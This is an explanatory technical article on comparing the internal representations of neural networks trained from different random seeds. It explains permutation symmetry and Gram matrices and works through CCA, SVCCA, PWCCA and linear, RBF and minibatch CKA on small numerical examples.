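# Do independently initialised neural networks learn similar internal representations? What canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment measure

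## Networks, seeds and what it means to compare two layers

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer of 512 neurons turns each input into a list of 512 activations, which is the layer's representation of that input.

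Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones. The random values come from a number generator, and a single number, the random seed, determines everything the generator produces. Two runs compared "across seeds" share their architecture, data and training procedure and differ only in the seed. The seed often controls more than the starting weights. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models of the Pythia family with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, and the seed determined both the starting weights and which data went into each training batch.

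Runs of this kind usually reach about the same accuracy. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained the same image classifier from four random starts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The four copies classified between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of the validation images correctly. Li and colleagues asked whether the copies had learned largely the same features, or very different features that happen to work equally well. Accuracy cannot settle this, because networks with similar accuracy can still give different answers. Pythia models of the same size also scored alike across seeds, apart from two outlying runs at the largest size. Yet their individual multiple-choice answers agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

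### Same function, different weights

Networks with different weights can be equally accurate partly because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU neurons. Neuron 1 computes max(0, x), neuron 2 computes max(0, 2 − x), and the output is the first activation plus three times the second. In a second network, the neurons are swapped along with their outgoing weights, so neuron 1 computes max(0, 2 − x) and has outgoing weight 3, while neuron 2 computes max(0, x) and has outgoing weight 1. The two networks give the same output for every x. But when x is between 0 and 2, neuron 1's activation rises with x in the first network and falls in the second, so someone who compares only those two neurons may conclude that the networks work differently.

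*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces this permutation symmetry to work by Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. It holds for any layer that applies the same nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons in such a layer only reorders its activations, and a matching change to the next layer's weights undoes the reordering. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of equivalent copies at 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with roughly 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Only the random seed determines which copy a training run reaches.

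Ainsworth and colleagues tested whether reordering neurons accounts for most of the difference between two runs. They permuted the neurons of one network to match another as closely as possible, then measured the error along a straight line between the two sets of weights. For two independently trained image networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, the error did not rise between the endpoints. On ImageNet, the error still rose after the neurons were matched. They also constructed solutions that no permutation can connect without such a rise, so the CIFAR-10 result must depend on the training method as well as the architecture. Reordering therefore accounts for much of the difference between some networks, but others may differ in more than the order of their neurons.

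### The activation matrix

To compare two layers, researchers feed the same n inputs to both networks and record the activations. A layer's activation matrix X has one row per input and one column per neuron, so a layer of width p has an n × p matrix. For the two-neuron network above and the inputs 0, 1 and 5, the rows of X are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (5, 0).

There are two ways to read such a table. The first is by column. Each column lists one neuron's responses to all the inputs, so neuron 1 becomes the vector (0, 1, 5) in a space with one axis per input. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, use this reading to treat a layer as the subspace its neurons span, which is the set of all sums of multiples of the columns. In a toy demonstration, they trained two small networks on the same task from different initialisations. The most active neurons of the two networks traced quite different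 curves over the dataset, but suitable combinations of neurons traced almost identical ones, up to a change of sign.

A row, by contrast, gives the position of one input in a space with one axis per neuron, so the whole matrix is a cloud of n points. The natural way to compare two layers is then by how close the inputs lie to one another in each. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) works on the columns, whereas the usual motivation for centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the rows.

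Before comparing layers, researchers usually centre each matrix by subtracting from each column its mean over the n inputs. In the example, the means are 2 and 1, and the centred rows are (−2, 1), (−1, 0) and (3, −1). Centring moves the cloud of points so that its mean is at the origin, without changing the distances between points. This loses nothing important, because the next layer's biases could supply the same constant.

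### Permutation, rotation and invertible linear maps

The main difficulty, which centring does not solve, is that the same input has different coordinates in each run. Direct numerical comparison therefore fails, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes. Researchers have to decide which changes of coordinates to treat as harmless. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) list six groups of transformations that researchers have treated as harmless, and three of them matter most for comparisons across seeds.

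A permutation reorders the columns. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects the whole cloud about the origin without changing its shape, and each new column can mix several old ones. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the cloud, as long as another linear map can undo the change. Every permutation is an orthogonal transformation, and every orthogonal transformation is an invertible linear map.

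The table shows the result of applying one transformation from each family to the centred activations (a, b) of the example. The permutation gives (b, a). The rotation, through about 53 degrees, gives (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b). The invertible map gives (a + 4b, b).

| | Centred | Permuted | Rotated | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 0 | (−2, 1) | (1, −2) | (−2.0, −1.0) | (2, 1) |
| Input 1 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−1, 0) |
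| Input 5 | (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2.6, 1.8) | (−1, −1) |
| Distance between inputs 1 and 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| Distance between inputs 1 and 5 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 1.00 |
| Outgoing weights that restore the output | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (−1.8, 2.6) | (1, −1) |

With the outgoing weights in the last row and a constant of 5, all four versions produce the original network's outputs of 6, 4 and 5. The same is possible for any layer that feeds a linear step. If an invertible matrix A turns the activations X into XA, replacing the next weights W with A⁻¹W leaves the product XW unchanged (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*). But the geometry can change a great deal. The permutation and the rotation keep input 1 close to input 0 and far from input 5, whereas the invertible map makes input 5 its nearest neighbour. Researchers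 disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore such a change.

The next layer may be able to undo a transformation that the layer itself could not have produced. Zhao and colleagues tabulate the exact symmetries of common components. In a network without nonlinear functions, the weights can be changed to apply any invertible map to a hidden layer while preserving the network's function. With ReLU, this holds only for permutations of the neurons and positive rescaling of each one. A ReLU layer could not produce the rotation in the table, for example, because applying it to the uncentred activations for input 0 would require neuron 1 to output −1.6, and a ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number.

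Other parts of a network are less restrictive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the residual stream in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, and no operation in it singles out the individual neuron axes. Rotating the stream and changing the weights to match preserves the computation. So individual neurons may be meaningful units in one part of a model and arbitrary coordinates in another.

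### Principal components and the Gram matrix

Layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons, and the points in the cloud rarely spread evenly in all directions. The first principal component is the direction along which the centred points vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example, the first component is roughly (0.94, −0.34), so neuron 1 rises as neuron 2 falls along it, and it accounts for almost 99 per cent of the variance.

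A direction can hold a large share of the variance in a layer's activations without being important to the output. In this small network, the outgoing weights, 1 and 3, point almost exactly along the second component, which holds 1 per cent of the variance in the activations but produces about 95 per cent of the variation in the output. The numbers are contrived, but real layers can combine variance and importance to the output in any proportion, so a measure that weights directions by variance and one that weights them all equally may give different results for the same pair of networks.

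The Gram matrix, XXᵀ, is an n by n matrix built from the rows of X. Its entry for two inputs is the inner product of their representations, found by multiplying the two rows number by number and adding the results. For the centred example, its rows are (5, 2, −7), (2, 1, −3) and (−7, −3, 10). The entry for inputs 0 and 1 is positive, 2, because they lie on the same side of the origin, while the entry for inputs 0 and 5 is negative, −7, because they lie on opposite sides. The distance between any two inputs can also be calculated from the matrix. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the squared distance as the sum of the two inputs' diagonal entries minus twice the entry they share. For inputs 0 and 1 this is 5 + 1 − 4 = 2, the square of the 1.41 in the table above.

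Two layers of different widths have Gram matrices of the same size if they receive the same inputs, so the matrices are easy to compare. Permuting or rotating the neurons leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows this for permutations by writing the matrix as a sum with one term per neuron, whose value doesn't depend on the order of the terms. But the invertible map in the example changes the matrix's rows to (5, −2, −3), (−2, 1, 1) and (−3, 1, 2).

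Different seeds can produce representations that differ by more than a permutation or rotation, either of which would leave the Gram matrix unchanged. Theiss and colleagues showed this by training two-neuron ReLU networks from random starts on XOR, a task in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks reached six distinct solutions in two families. Both families solve the task, but the Gram matrices of solutions from opposite families are nearly uncorrelated. The families also compute different functions away from the four XOR inputs, so they match only in task performance. Two neurons leave little room for the same features to appear in every run, so the result shows that such divergence is possible but not how often it happens in large networks.

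### Why the answer matters for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal workings. The work is slow, and researchers usually do it on a single trained network. If each training run learns its own representation, an explanation of one network may not hold for another, even when both have the same design, data and accuracy.

Researchers discuss this as universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) distinguishes strong universality, in which similarly trained models all develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which models share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out some computation. The paper's experiments on small networks that learned operations from group theory favoured the weak form. Barez and colleagues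 conclude that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not carry over to others.

Language models show signs of the problem. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports that in the smallest Pythia model, the ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words develops in much the same way in every seed, but the attention heads (components that move information between words) most responsible for it are in different layers. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a circuit from a model of medical data as an account of the disease unless it reappears when the model is retrained from other seeds.

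A change of coordinates can make a tool fitted to one network's activations fail on another's, even without changing the information they carry. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of simpler features. A dictionary from one seed of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model reconstructed another seed's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the dictionary worked nearly as well as on its own network. This suggests that explanations can be reused across seeds, at least at this size, once the rotation has been found.

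Researchers have defended three answers to whether two seeds yield the same representation. The first is that they do not. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes runs whose representations look markedly different early in training and stay that way. The second is that the representations agree up to a rotation, which fits Kornblith and colleagues' finding that the leading principal components are similar across seeds. The third is that a similarity score means little until someone relates it to what the networks do, because networks with similar outputs may have dissimilar representations, as Klabunde and colleagues point out.

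## How CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA are computed

Three layers small enough to work through by hand can show what each measure calculates and why the scores differ. Each layer has two neurons and receives the same four inputs. The activations come from three patterns over those inputs:

u₁ = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

u₂ = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

u₃ = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2

The patterns u₁, u₂ and u₃ each have a mean of 0 and a length of 1, and no two are correlated. Layer X has columns 10u₁ and u₂, layer Y has 10u₁ and u₃, and layer Z has 10u₃ and u₂.

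| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) | (5, 0.5) |
| Input 2 | (5, −0.5) | (5, −0.5) | (−5, −0.5) |
| Input 3 | (−5, 0.5) | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) |
| Input 4 | (−5, −0.5) | (−5, 0.5) | (5, −0.5) |

Each layer has one strong neuron, which accounts for 100/101 of the variance, and one weak neuron, which accounts for the rest. X shares only the strong pattern with Y and only the weak pattern with Z.

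### Canonical correlation analysis

CCA looks for a combination of neurons in each layer such that the two combinations rise and fall together as closely as possible. A combination is a list of weights, w for the neurons of X and s for those of Y, and Xw and Ys are the resulting activations over the n inputs. For centred layers, the first canonical correlation is the highest correlation that any choice of weights can produce:

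ρ₁ = max over w and s of wᵀXᵀYs / √(wᵀXᵀXw · sᵀYᵀYs)

The second canonical correlation is the highest correlation between a new pair of combinations that are uncorrelated with the first pair. Each later one is found the same way, with its pair uncorrelated with all the earlier pairs. If the layers have p₁ and p₂ neurons, with p₁ ≤ p₂, there are p₁ canonical correlations, each between 0 and 1.

Finding them takes no trial and error. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the standard solution, which begins with a change of variables. Put w = (XᵀX)^(−1/2)c and s = (YᵀY)^(−1/2)d. The denominator then shrinks to the length of c times the length of d, and the numerator becomes cᵀMd, where

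M = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2)

This step, called whitening, rescales each layer until its activations vary equally in every direction. XᵀY contains the covariances between the neurons of X and those of Y, up to a constant factor, so M is the whitened cross-covariance. A singular value decomposition splits M into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The stretch factors, called singular values, are the canonical correlations, and the axes give the best choices of c and d.

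In the example, XᵀX and YᵀY both have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 100, for the two strong neurons. Whitening divides it by 10 × 10, so M's only nonzero entry is 1 and the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The only nonzero entry of XᵀZ is 1, for the two weak neurons. Whitening divides it by 1 × 1, so the canonical correlations are again 1 and 0.

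To get one number from the list, Kornblith and colleagues consider two summaries, the mean correlation and the mean squared correlation:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ₁)/p₁

mean squared CCA = (ρ₁² + … + ρₚ₁²)/p₁

The mean canonical correlation and the mean squared canonical correlation are both 0.5 for X and Y, and also for X and Z. They agree here only because every correlation is 0 or 1. If two layers had canonical correlations that were all 0.5, the mean would be 0.5 and the mean square would be 0.25, so readers need to know which one a reported "CCA similarity" refers to.

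CCA gives the two pairs the same score because whitening removes the information about which pattern was strong. Whitening also magnifies weak directions, including any that hold mostly noise. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that small perturbations can disturb CCA when a layer has a large condition number (its largest singular value is many times its smallest).

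### SVCCA

Raghu and colleagues removed the weak directions before running CCA. Their method, singular vector CCA, has three steps:

1. Apply a singular value decomposition to each centred activation matrix, and keep the leading principal components until they explain 99 per cent of the variance.
2. Run CCA on the components that remain.
3. Average the canonical correlations, dividing by the number of components in the smaller of the two sets.

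Raghu and colleagues used truncation partly because of noise and partly to distinguish two cases in which plain CCA gives the same canonical correlations. In the first case, a layer with 50 dimensions matches 50 of the 200 dimensions of a second layer, whose other 150 are noise. In the second case, it matches 50 of the 200 dimensions of a third layer, whose other 150 are useful. If the noise has low variance, truncation removes it from the second layer but keeps the third layer's useful dimensions.

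In the example, the strong neuron explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99.01 per cent, which just passes the threshold. SVCCA therefore drops the weak neuron from every layer. For X and Y, it compares u₁ with u₁, which gives 1, and for X and Z, it compares u₁ with u₃, which gives 0.

Those scores depend on whether the 99 per cent threshold applies to variance or to singular values. The main text of the SVCCA paper uses variance, but the formula in its appendix sums singular values, and variance is proportional to their squares. The singular values of X are 10 and 1, so the first accounts for only 10/11 of their sum, or 90.9 per cent. Under the appendix formula, SVCCA therefore keeps both components of every layer and gives the same result as plain CCA, a score of 0.5 for both pairs. A threshold on singular values never keeps fewer components than the same threshold on variance, because squaring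 raises the share of the largest values.

A sharp cut-off can also make the score change abruptly. If the strong neurons had a scale of 9.9 instead of 10, they would explain 98.99 per cent of the variance. SVCCA would then keep both components even under the variance rule, and the score for X and Y would drop from 1 to 0.5.

Truncation also removes some of CCA's invariance to invertible linear maps. Kornblith and colleagues point out that SVCCA is invariant only if the map leaves the retained subspace unchanged. For example, shrinking the strong neuron of X tenfold and enlarging the weak one tenfold is an invertible map. Plain CCA between X and Y stays at 0.5, but SVCCA now retains u₂ from X and u₁ from Y, so its score falls from 1 to 0.

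### PWCCA

Morcos and colleagues proposed keeping every direction but weighting some more than others. They proposed this because, when they compared a layer at successive points in training with its final state, many canonical correlations were still changing well after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled early stayed stable for the rest of training, while the 100 least settled kept changing. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise that the network did not need for good performance.

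Their measure, projection-weighted CCA, weights each canonical correlation by how much of the layer's activity the corresponding direction accounts for. Let hᵢ be the activations of the i-th canonical combination of X over the inputs, scaled to length 1, and let xⱼ be the column of neuron j. Then

αᵢ = Σⱼ |hᵢ · xⱼ|

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

For X and Y, the perfectly correlated direction u₁ has weight 10 and the uncorrelated direction u₂ has weight 1, so the score is 10/11, or 0.909. For X and Z, the weights are the same, but u₂ is now perfectly correlated and u₁ is uncorrelated, so the score is 1/11, or 0.091.

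Morcos and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which two networks shared some dimensions and differed in others. As the unshared dimensions came to outnumber the shared ones, the unweighted mean increasingly underestimated the common structure. The projection-weighted mean was largely unaffected, and SVCCA fell between the two. This supports the method when the shared directions are also the active ones. But the weights measure activity rather than influence on the output, and these can differ widely, as in the two-neuron network of the previous section.

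The weights come from only one of the two layers, so the result can depend on which layer comes first. For example, another layer W with columns u₁ and 10u₃ shares u₁ with X, but u₁ is the strong pattern in X and the weak one in W. The score is 10/11 with weights from X and 1/11 with weights from W. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with this by adding the scores from the two directions.

The absolute values in the formula also tie the weights to individual neurons, so rotating a layer can change its PWCCA score. Using the squared products (hᵢ · xⱼ)² instead removes this dependence. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if these new weights multiply the squared correlations ρᵢ², the result equals the R² of a linear regression, the share of the variance in X that a linear prediction from Y can explain. In the example, R² is 100/101 for X and Y and 1/101 for X and Z.

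### From Gram matrices to CKA

In its linear form, CKA starts from each layer's Gram matrix, XXᵀ. The first rows for X, Y and Z, which hold the inner products of input 1 with all four inputs, are:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 25.25 | 24.75 | −24.75 | −25.25 |
| Y | 25.25 | 24.75 | −25.25 | −24.75 |
| Z | 25.25 | −25.25 | −24.75 | 24.75 |

In X and Y, input 1 lies close to input 2 and far from inputs 3 and 4. In Z, it lies close to input 4 instead.

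A natural way to compare two Gram matrices is to multiply them entry by entry and add the results. Large totals arise when the same pairs of inputs have large entries with the same sign in both matrices. The total for X and Y is 10,000, and the total for X and Z is 1. Kornblith and colleagues show that the same number comes from comparing neurons instead of inputs:

sum of products of entries = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

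Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and ‖·‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared inner products between each neuron in X and each neuron in Y. Reading the activation matrix by row or by column therefore leads to the same quantity.

Dividing by (n − 1)² gives the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, for linear comparisons. Statisticians proposed HSIC in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent, and it also allows nonlinear comparisons. A kernel is a function k that assigns a similarity to any two inputs from their activations. Let K be the table of these values for one layer and L the table for the other. Then

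HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)²

where H is the matrix that subtracts means: HKH is K with the mean of each row and each column removed. With the linear kernel, which is the plain inner product, and centred activations, this reduces to the formula above. It gives 10,000/9, about 1,111, for X and Y and 1/9, about 0.11, for X and Z.

HSIC has no fixed upper limit and grows with the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation in X would multiply its HSIC with Y by four. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by each layer's HSIC with itself:

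CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

For the linear kernel and centred activations this becomes

linear CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, the denominator is 10,001 for either pair. Linear CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or 0.9999, for X and Y, and 1/10,001, or 0.0001, for X and Z.

If each centred Gram matrix is unrolled into one long vector, CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, used this description to connect CKA with representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience that usually compares tables of distances between responses rather than tables of inner products. Williams showed that RSA gives exactly the linear CKA score when it uses squared distances,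 a cosine comparison and the same centring step.

Without the centring, the scores differ. Williams gives an example with two arrangements of three inputs in two dimensions. Linear CKA between them is 0, but uncentred RSA is about 1/3, the lowest value possible for three points in the plane. Other versions of RSA are not equivalent to CKA. The original version of RSA ranked the entries of each table and correlated the ranks, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes.

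### The identity that links CCA and CKA

CCA and linear CKA look like different calculations, but both add up the same overlaps between principal components. To see this, write each Gram matrix as a sum over the layer's components:

XXᵀ = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ and YYᵀ = Σⱼ μⱼbⱼbⱼᵀ

The vector aᵢ lists the positions of the n inputs along component i of X, rescaled to length 1. The number λᵢ is the sum of the squared positions before rescaling, so it is proportional to the variance that the component explains. The vectors bⱼ and numbers μⱼ describe Y in the same way. In the example, layer X has a₁ = u₁ with λ₁ = 100, and a₂ = u₂ with λ₂ = 1.

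Now substitute both sums into tr(XXᵀYYᵀ). Each pair of components contributes λᵢμⱼ times the trace of aᵢaᵢᵀbⱼbⱼᵀ, and that trace is (aᵢ · bⱼ)², the squared overlap between the two components. When X is compared with itself, different components have no overlap, and only the sum of the λᵢ² remains. This gives the formula that Kornblith and colleagues derive:

linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ(aᵢ · bⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

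For CCA, whitening sets every λᵢ and μⱼ to 1. The whitened cross-covariance M then holds the overlaps aᵢ · bⱼ, apart from rotations that do not affect its singular values. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to the squares of its entries, so

mean squared CCA = Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · bⱼ)² / p₁

Both formulas use the same overlaps, but CKA multiplies each one by the variances of its two components, while CCA weights them all equally. X has one overlap of 1 with Y, between components with λ = μ = 100, and one overlap of 1 with Z, between components with λ = μ = 1. CCA cannot distinguish the two pairs, whereas CKA gives the first overlap 10,000 times the weight of the second.

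| Measure | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of singular values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 1 | 0 |
| PWCCA | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Canonical ridge, a regularised form of CCA, gives a continuous range of scores between CCA and linear CKA. It adds a constant κ to the variances before whitening, so that weak directions are magnified less. Kornblith and colleagues show that this replaces each λ in the CKA formula with λ/(λ + κ). When κ is 0, every weight is 1 and, for layers of equal width, the score is the mean squared CCA. As κ grows without limit, the score approaches linear CKA. For X and Y the score is 0.5 at κ = 0, about 0.80 at κ = 1 and about 0.99 at κ = 10. For X and Z it falls from 0.5 to 0.20 and then 0.01 at the same values of κ.

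Kornblith and colleagues advised against canonical ridge for exploratory work because someone would have to choose κ, and the choice would make the meaning of "similarity" less clear. But linear CKA also involves a choice, since there is no mathematical reason why λ must be the correct weight. Kornblith and colleagues left open whether other weightings would suit some purposes better.

### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

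The main alternative to the linear kernel is the radial basis function, or RBF, kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²))

The kernel equals 1 when two inputs have identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. Williams shows that the kernel preserves differences among small distances but treats all large distances as nearly the same. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes, a small bandwidth therefore makes CKA depend more on local structure, meaning which inputs are close neighbours, than on the overall shape of the cloud of activations.

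Researchers usually set the bandwidth σ relative to the median distance between inputs, so that doubling all the activations does not change the score. Kornblith and colleagues tried 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 times the median and found that RBF and linear CKA gave similar results in most of their experiments. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of models that predict how drugs work, set σ² to the median squared distance, which makes σ about equal to the median distance.

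In *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, Alvarez explains why the choice of kernel often makes little difference. When the bandwidth σ is large, the exponential in the Gaussian kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − x′‖²/(2σ²). Centring removes the constant 1 and turns the squared-distance term into the centred linear Gram matrix divided by σ². Rescaling a Gram matrix doesn't change CKA, so the score approaches linear CKA, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The argument depends on centring, and Alvarez gives a counterexample for the uncentred version.

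How large σ must be depends on the layer. Alvarez defines a representation's eccentricity ρ (unrelated to the canonical correlations) as the largest distance between two inputs divided by the median distance. Bandwidths well above ρ, in units of the median distance, give essentially the linear score. Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, traced this to the fact that, at large bandwidths, the space in which the RBF kernel acts as an inner product has the same shape as the original activation space, apart from scale.

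Alvarez tested the result on 12 small datasets by comparing the hidden layers of simple networks, with 50 training runs for each dataset and width. Bandwidths of a quarter of the median or less changed the score by more than 20 per cent on several classification datasets. On one, a set of DNA sequences, the change exceeded 70 per cent in the wider networks. On most of the regression datasets, the two kernels gave similar scores at every bandwidth, so the effect of the kernel is hard to predict without computing both scores.

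In the example, where the median distance is 10 and ρ is about 1.005, RBF CKA between X and Y stays above 0.999 at every bandwidth. Between X and Z it rises from 0.005 when σ equals the median to 0.13 at a fifth of the median, 0.49 at a tenth and 0.97 at a twentieth. At the smallest bandwidth, each input is similar to almost nothing but itself, as it would be in any layer with distinct inputs. So the score of 0.97 comes from the diagonals of the kernel matrices and does not mean that the layers agree about which inputs belong together. They disagree completely, since input 1's nearest neighbour is input 2 in X and input 4 in Z. A high CKA score at a very small bandwidth can therefore be uninformative.

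### Turning a convolutional layer into a matrix

The formulas need one row per example and one column per neuron, but many image networks do not produce activations in that form. A convolutional layer applies the same set of small filters at every position of an image. The output for one image is a block of numbers with a height, a width and a number of channels, one channel for each filter. For example, a layer with 32 channels and a grid of 16 × 16 positions produces 8,192 numbers per image. With 10,000 images there are at least three ways to arrange them:

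| Treatment | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Flatten: every position of every channel is a neuron | 10,000 | 8,192 |
| Average each channel over all positions | 10,000 | 32 |
| Treat every position as a separate example | 2,560,000 | 32 |

Raghu and colleagues recommended the last arrangement for comparing the same layer in two networks, because the positions correspond exactly. They recommended flattening for comparing different layers, since the positions may not match. Morcos and colleagues averaged over positions, which discards information about where in the image a feature occurred. *Object Detector Differences when using Synthetic and Real Training Data* (2023) flattened every layer and computed CKA on 200 road images.

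How a channel's positions are arranged in the matrix can matter as much as which measure is used. Suppose the two columns of each example layer are two positions of a single channel rather than separate neurons. Flattening leaves the matrices unchanged, so mean CCA is 0.5 for both pairs. Averaging reduces each layer to one column, so CCA becomes an ordinary correlation, which is 100/101, or 0.99, for X and Y, and 1/101, or 0.01, for X and Z. Treating the positions as extra examples gives the same two numbers in this example, so both methods make CCA behave much like PWCCA here.

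Flattened early layers can be so wide that CCA needs an impractical amount of memory. Raghu and colleagues reduced the memory needed by applying a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each channel as a sum of waves. The covariance matrix then splits into small blocks, one for each wave, that can be processed separately. The method is exact if the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image, and they found it approximately right for ordinary images.

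*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) used a different kernel for a version of CKA designed for ReLU layers. For each pair of images, the kernel multiplies the activations position by position within each channel, adds the products over positions and keeps the largest channel total. The researchers also considered comparing features at different locations, but this would have needed far more memory than they had.

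### Minibatch CKA

Computing CKA directly means holding a layer's activations for the whole dataset in memory, which is difficult for large networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, showed how to compute it from small batches of examples. Their method uses a different estimator of HSIC, one that is correct on average at any sample size, whereas the original estimator is biased in small samples. Let K̃ and L̃ be the kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let sum(·) be the total of all entries in a matrix. Then

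HSIC₁(K, L) = [tr(K̃L̃) + sum(K̃)·sum(L̃)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·sum(K̃L̃)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

CKA with HSIC₁ in place of HSIC is debiased CKA. For the minibatch version, the dataset is split at random into batches, and each batch i yields two small kernel matrices, Kᵢ and Lᵢ. The three HSIC terms are averaged over the batches before the division:

minibatch CKA = mean HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Lᵢ) / √(mean HSIC₁(Kᵢ, Kᵢ) · mean HSIC₁(Lᵢ, Lᵢ))

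Reversing these steps by computing a CKA score for each batch and then averaging the scores would give a different number, because the average of several ratios is not generally the ratio of the averages.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that their minibatch version converges to the value for the full dataset. HSIC₁ is an average over all possible sets of four different examples, and random batching gives every set the same chance of landing together in a batch. The expected value of the batch average is therefore the HSIC₁ of the whole dataset, and repeated passes with new random batches bring the average closer to it. Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 and went through the test set ten times. The minibatch result converges to the debiased score, so it can still differ from a score that another study computed on all the data with the original estimator.

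### Different calculations under the same name

"CKA" can refer to several different calculations. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 variants of CKA in the code accompanying five papers. The variants differ in the kernel, the estimator of HSIC and the form of the reported result.

The code used three estimators of CKA: the original, the unbiased one, and one that uses only the entries below the diagonal of the two centred kernel matrices, which is less biased than the original. Some code returns the CKA score, and some returns the angle whose cosine is CKA. Cloos and colleagues trace the angle to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, which introduced it because angles satisfy the mathematical requirements for a distance. Identical layers have a score of 1 and an angle of 0, and the angle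 grows as the score falls.

The example layers show how far apart the variants can be:

| Variant of CKA | X and Y | X and Z |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, original estimator | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| Linear, unbiased estimator | 0.9998 | −0.515 |
| Linear, entries below the diagonal | 0.9999 | −0.342 |
| RBF at 0.2 of the median, original estimator | 1.000 | 0.128 |
| Linear, original estimator, as an angle in radians | 0.014 | 1.571 |

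Negative scores are expected here, because an estimator that averages zero for unrelated layers must sometimes fall below zero. *MIRCID* notes that this happens in finite samples. The gaps in this example are extreme because it uses only four inputs, the minimum for the unbiased formula. They shrink as the number of inputs grows, but the differences due to the kernel and the form of the score may not.

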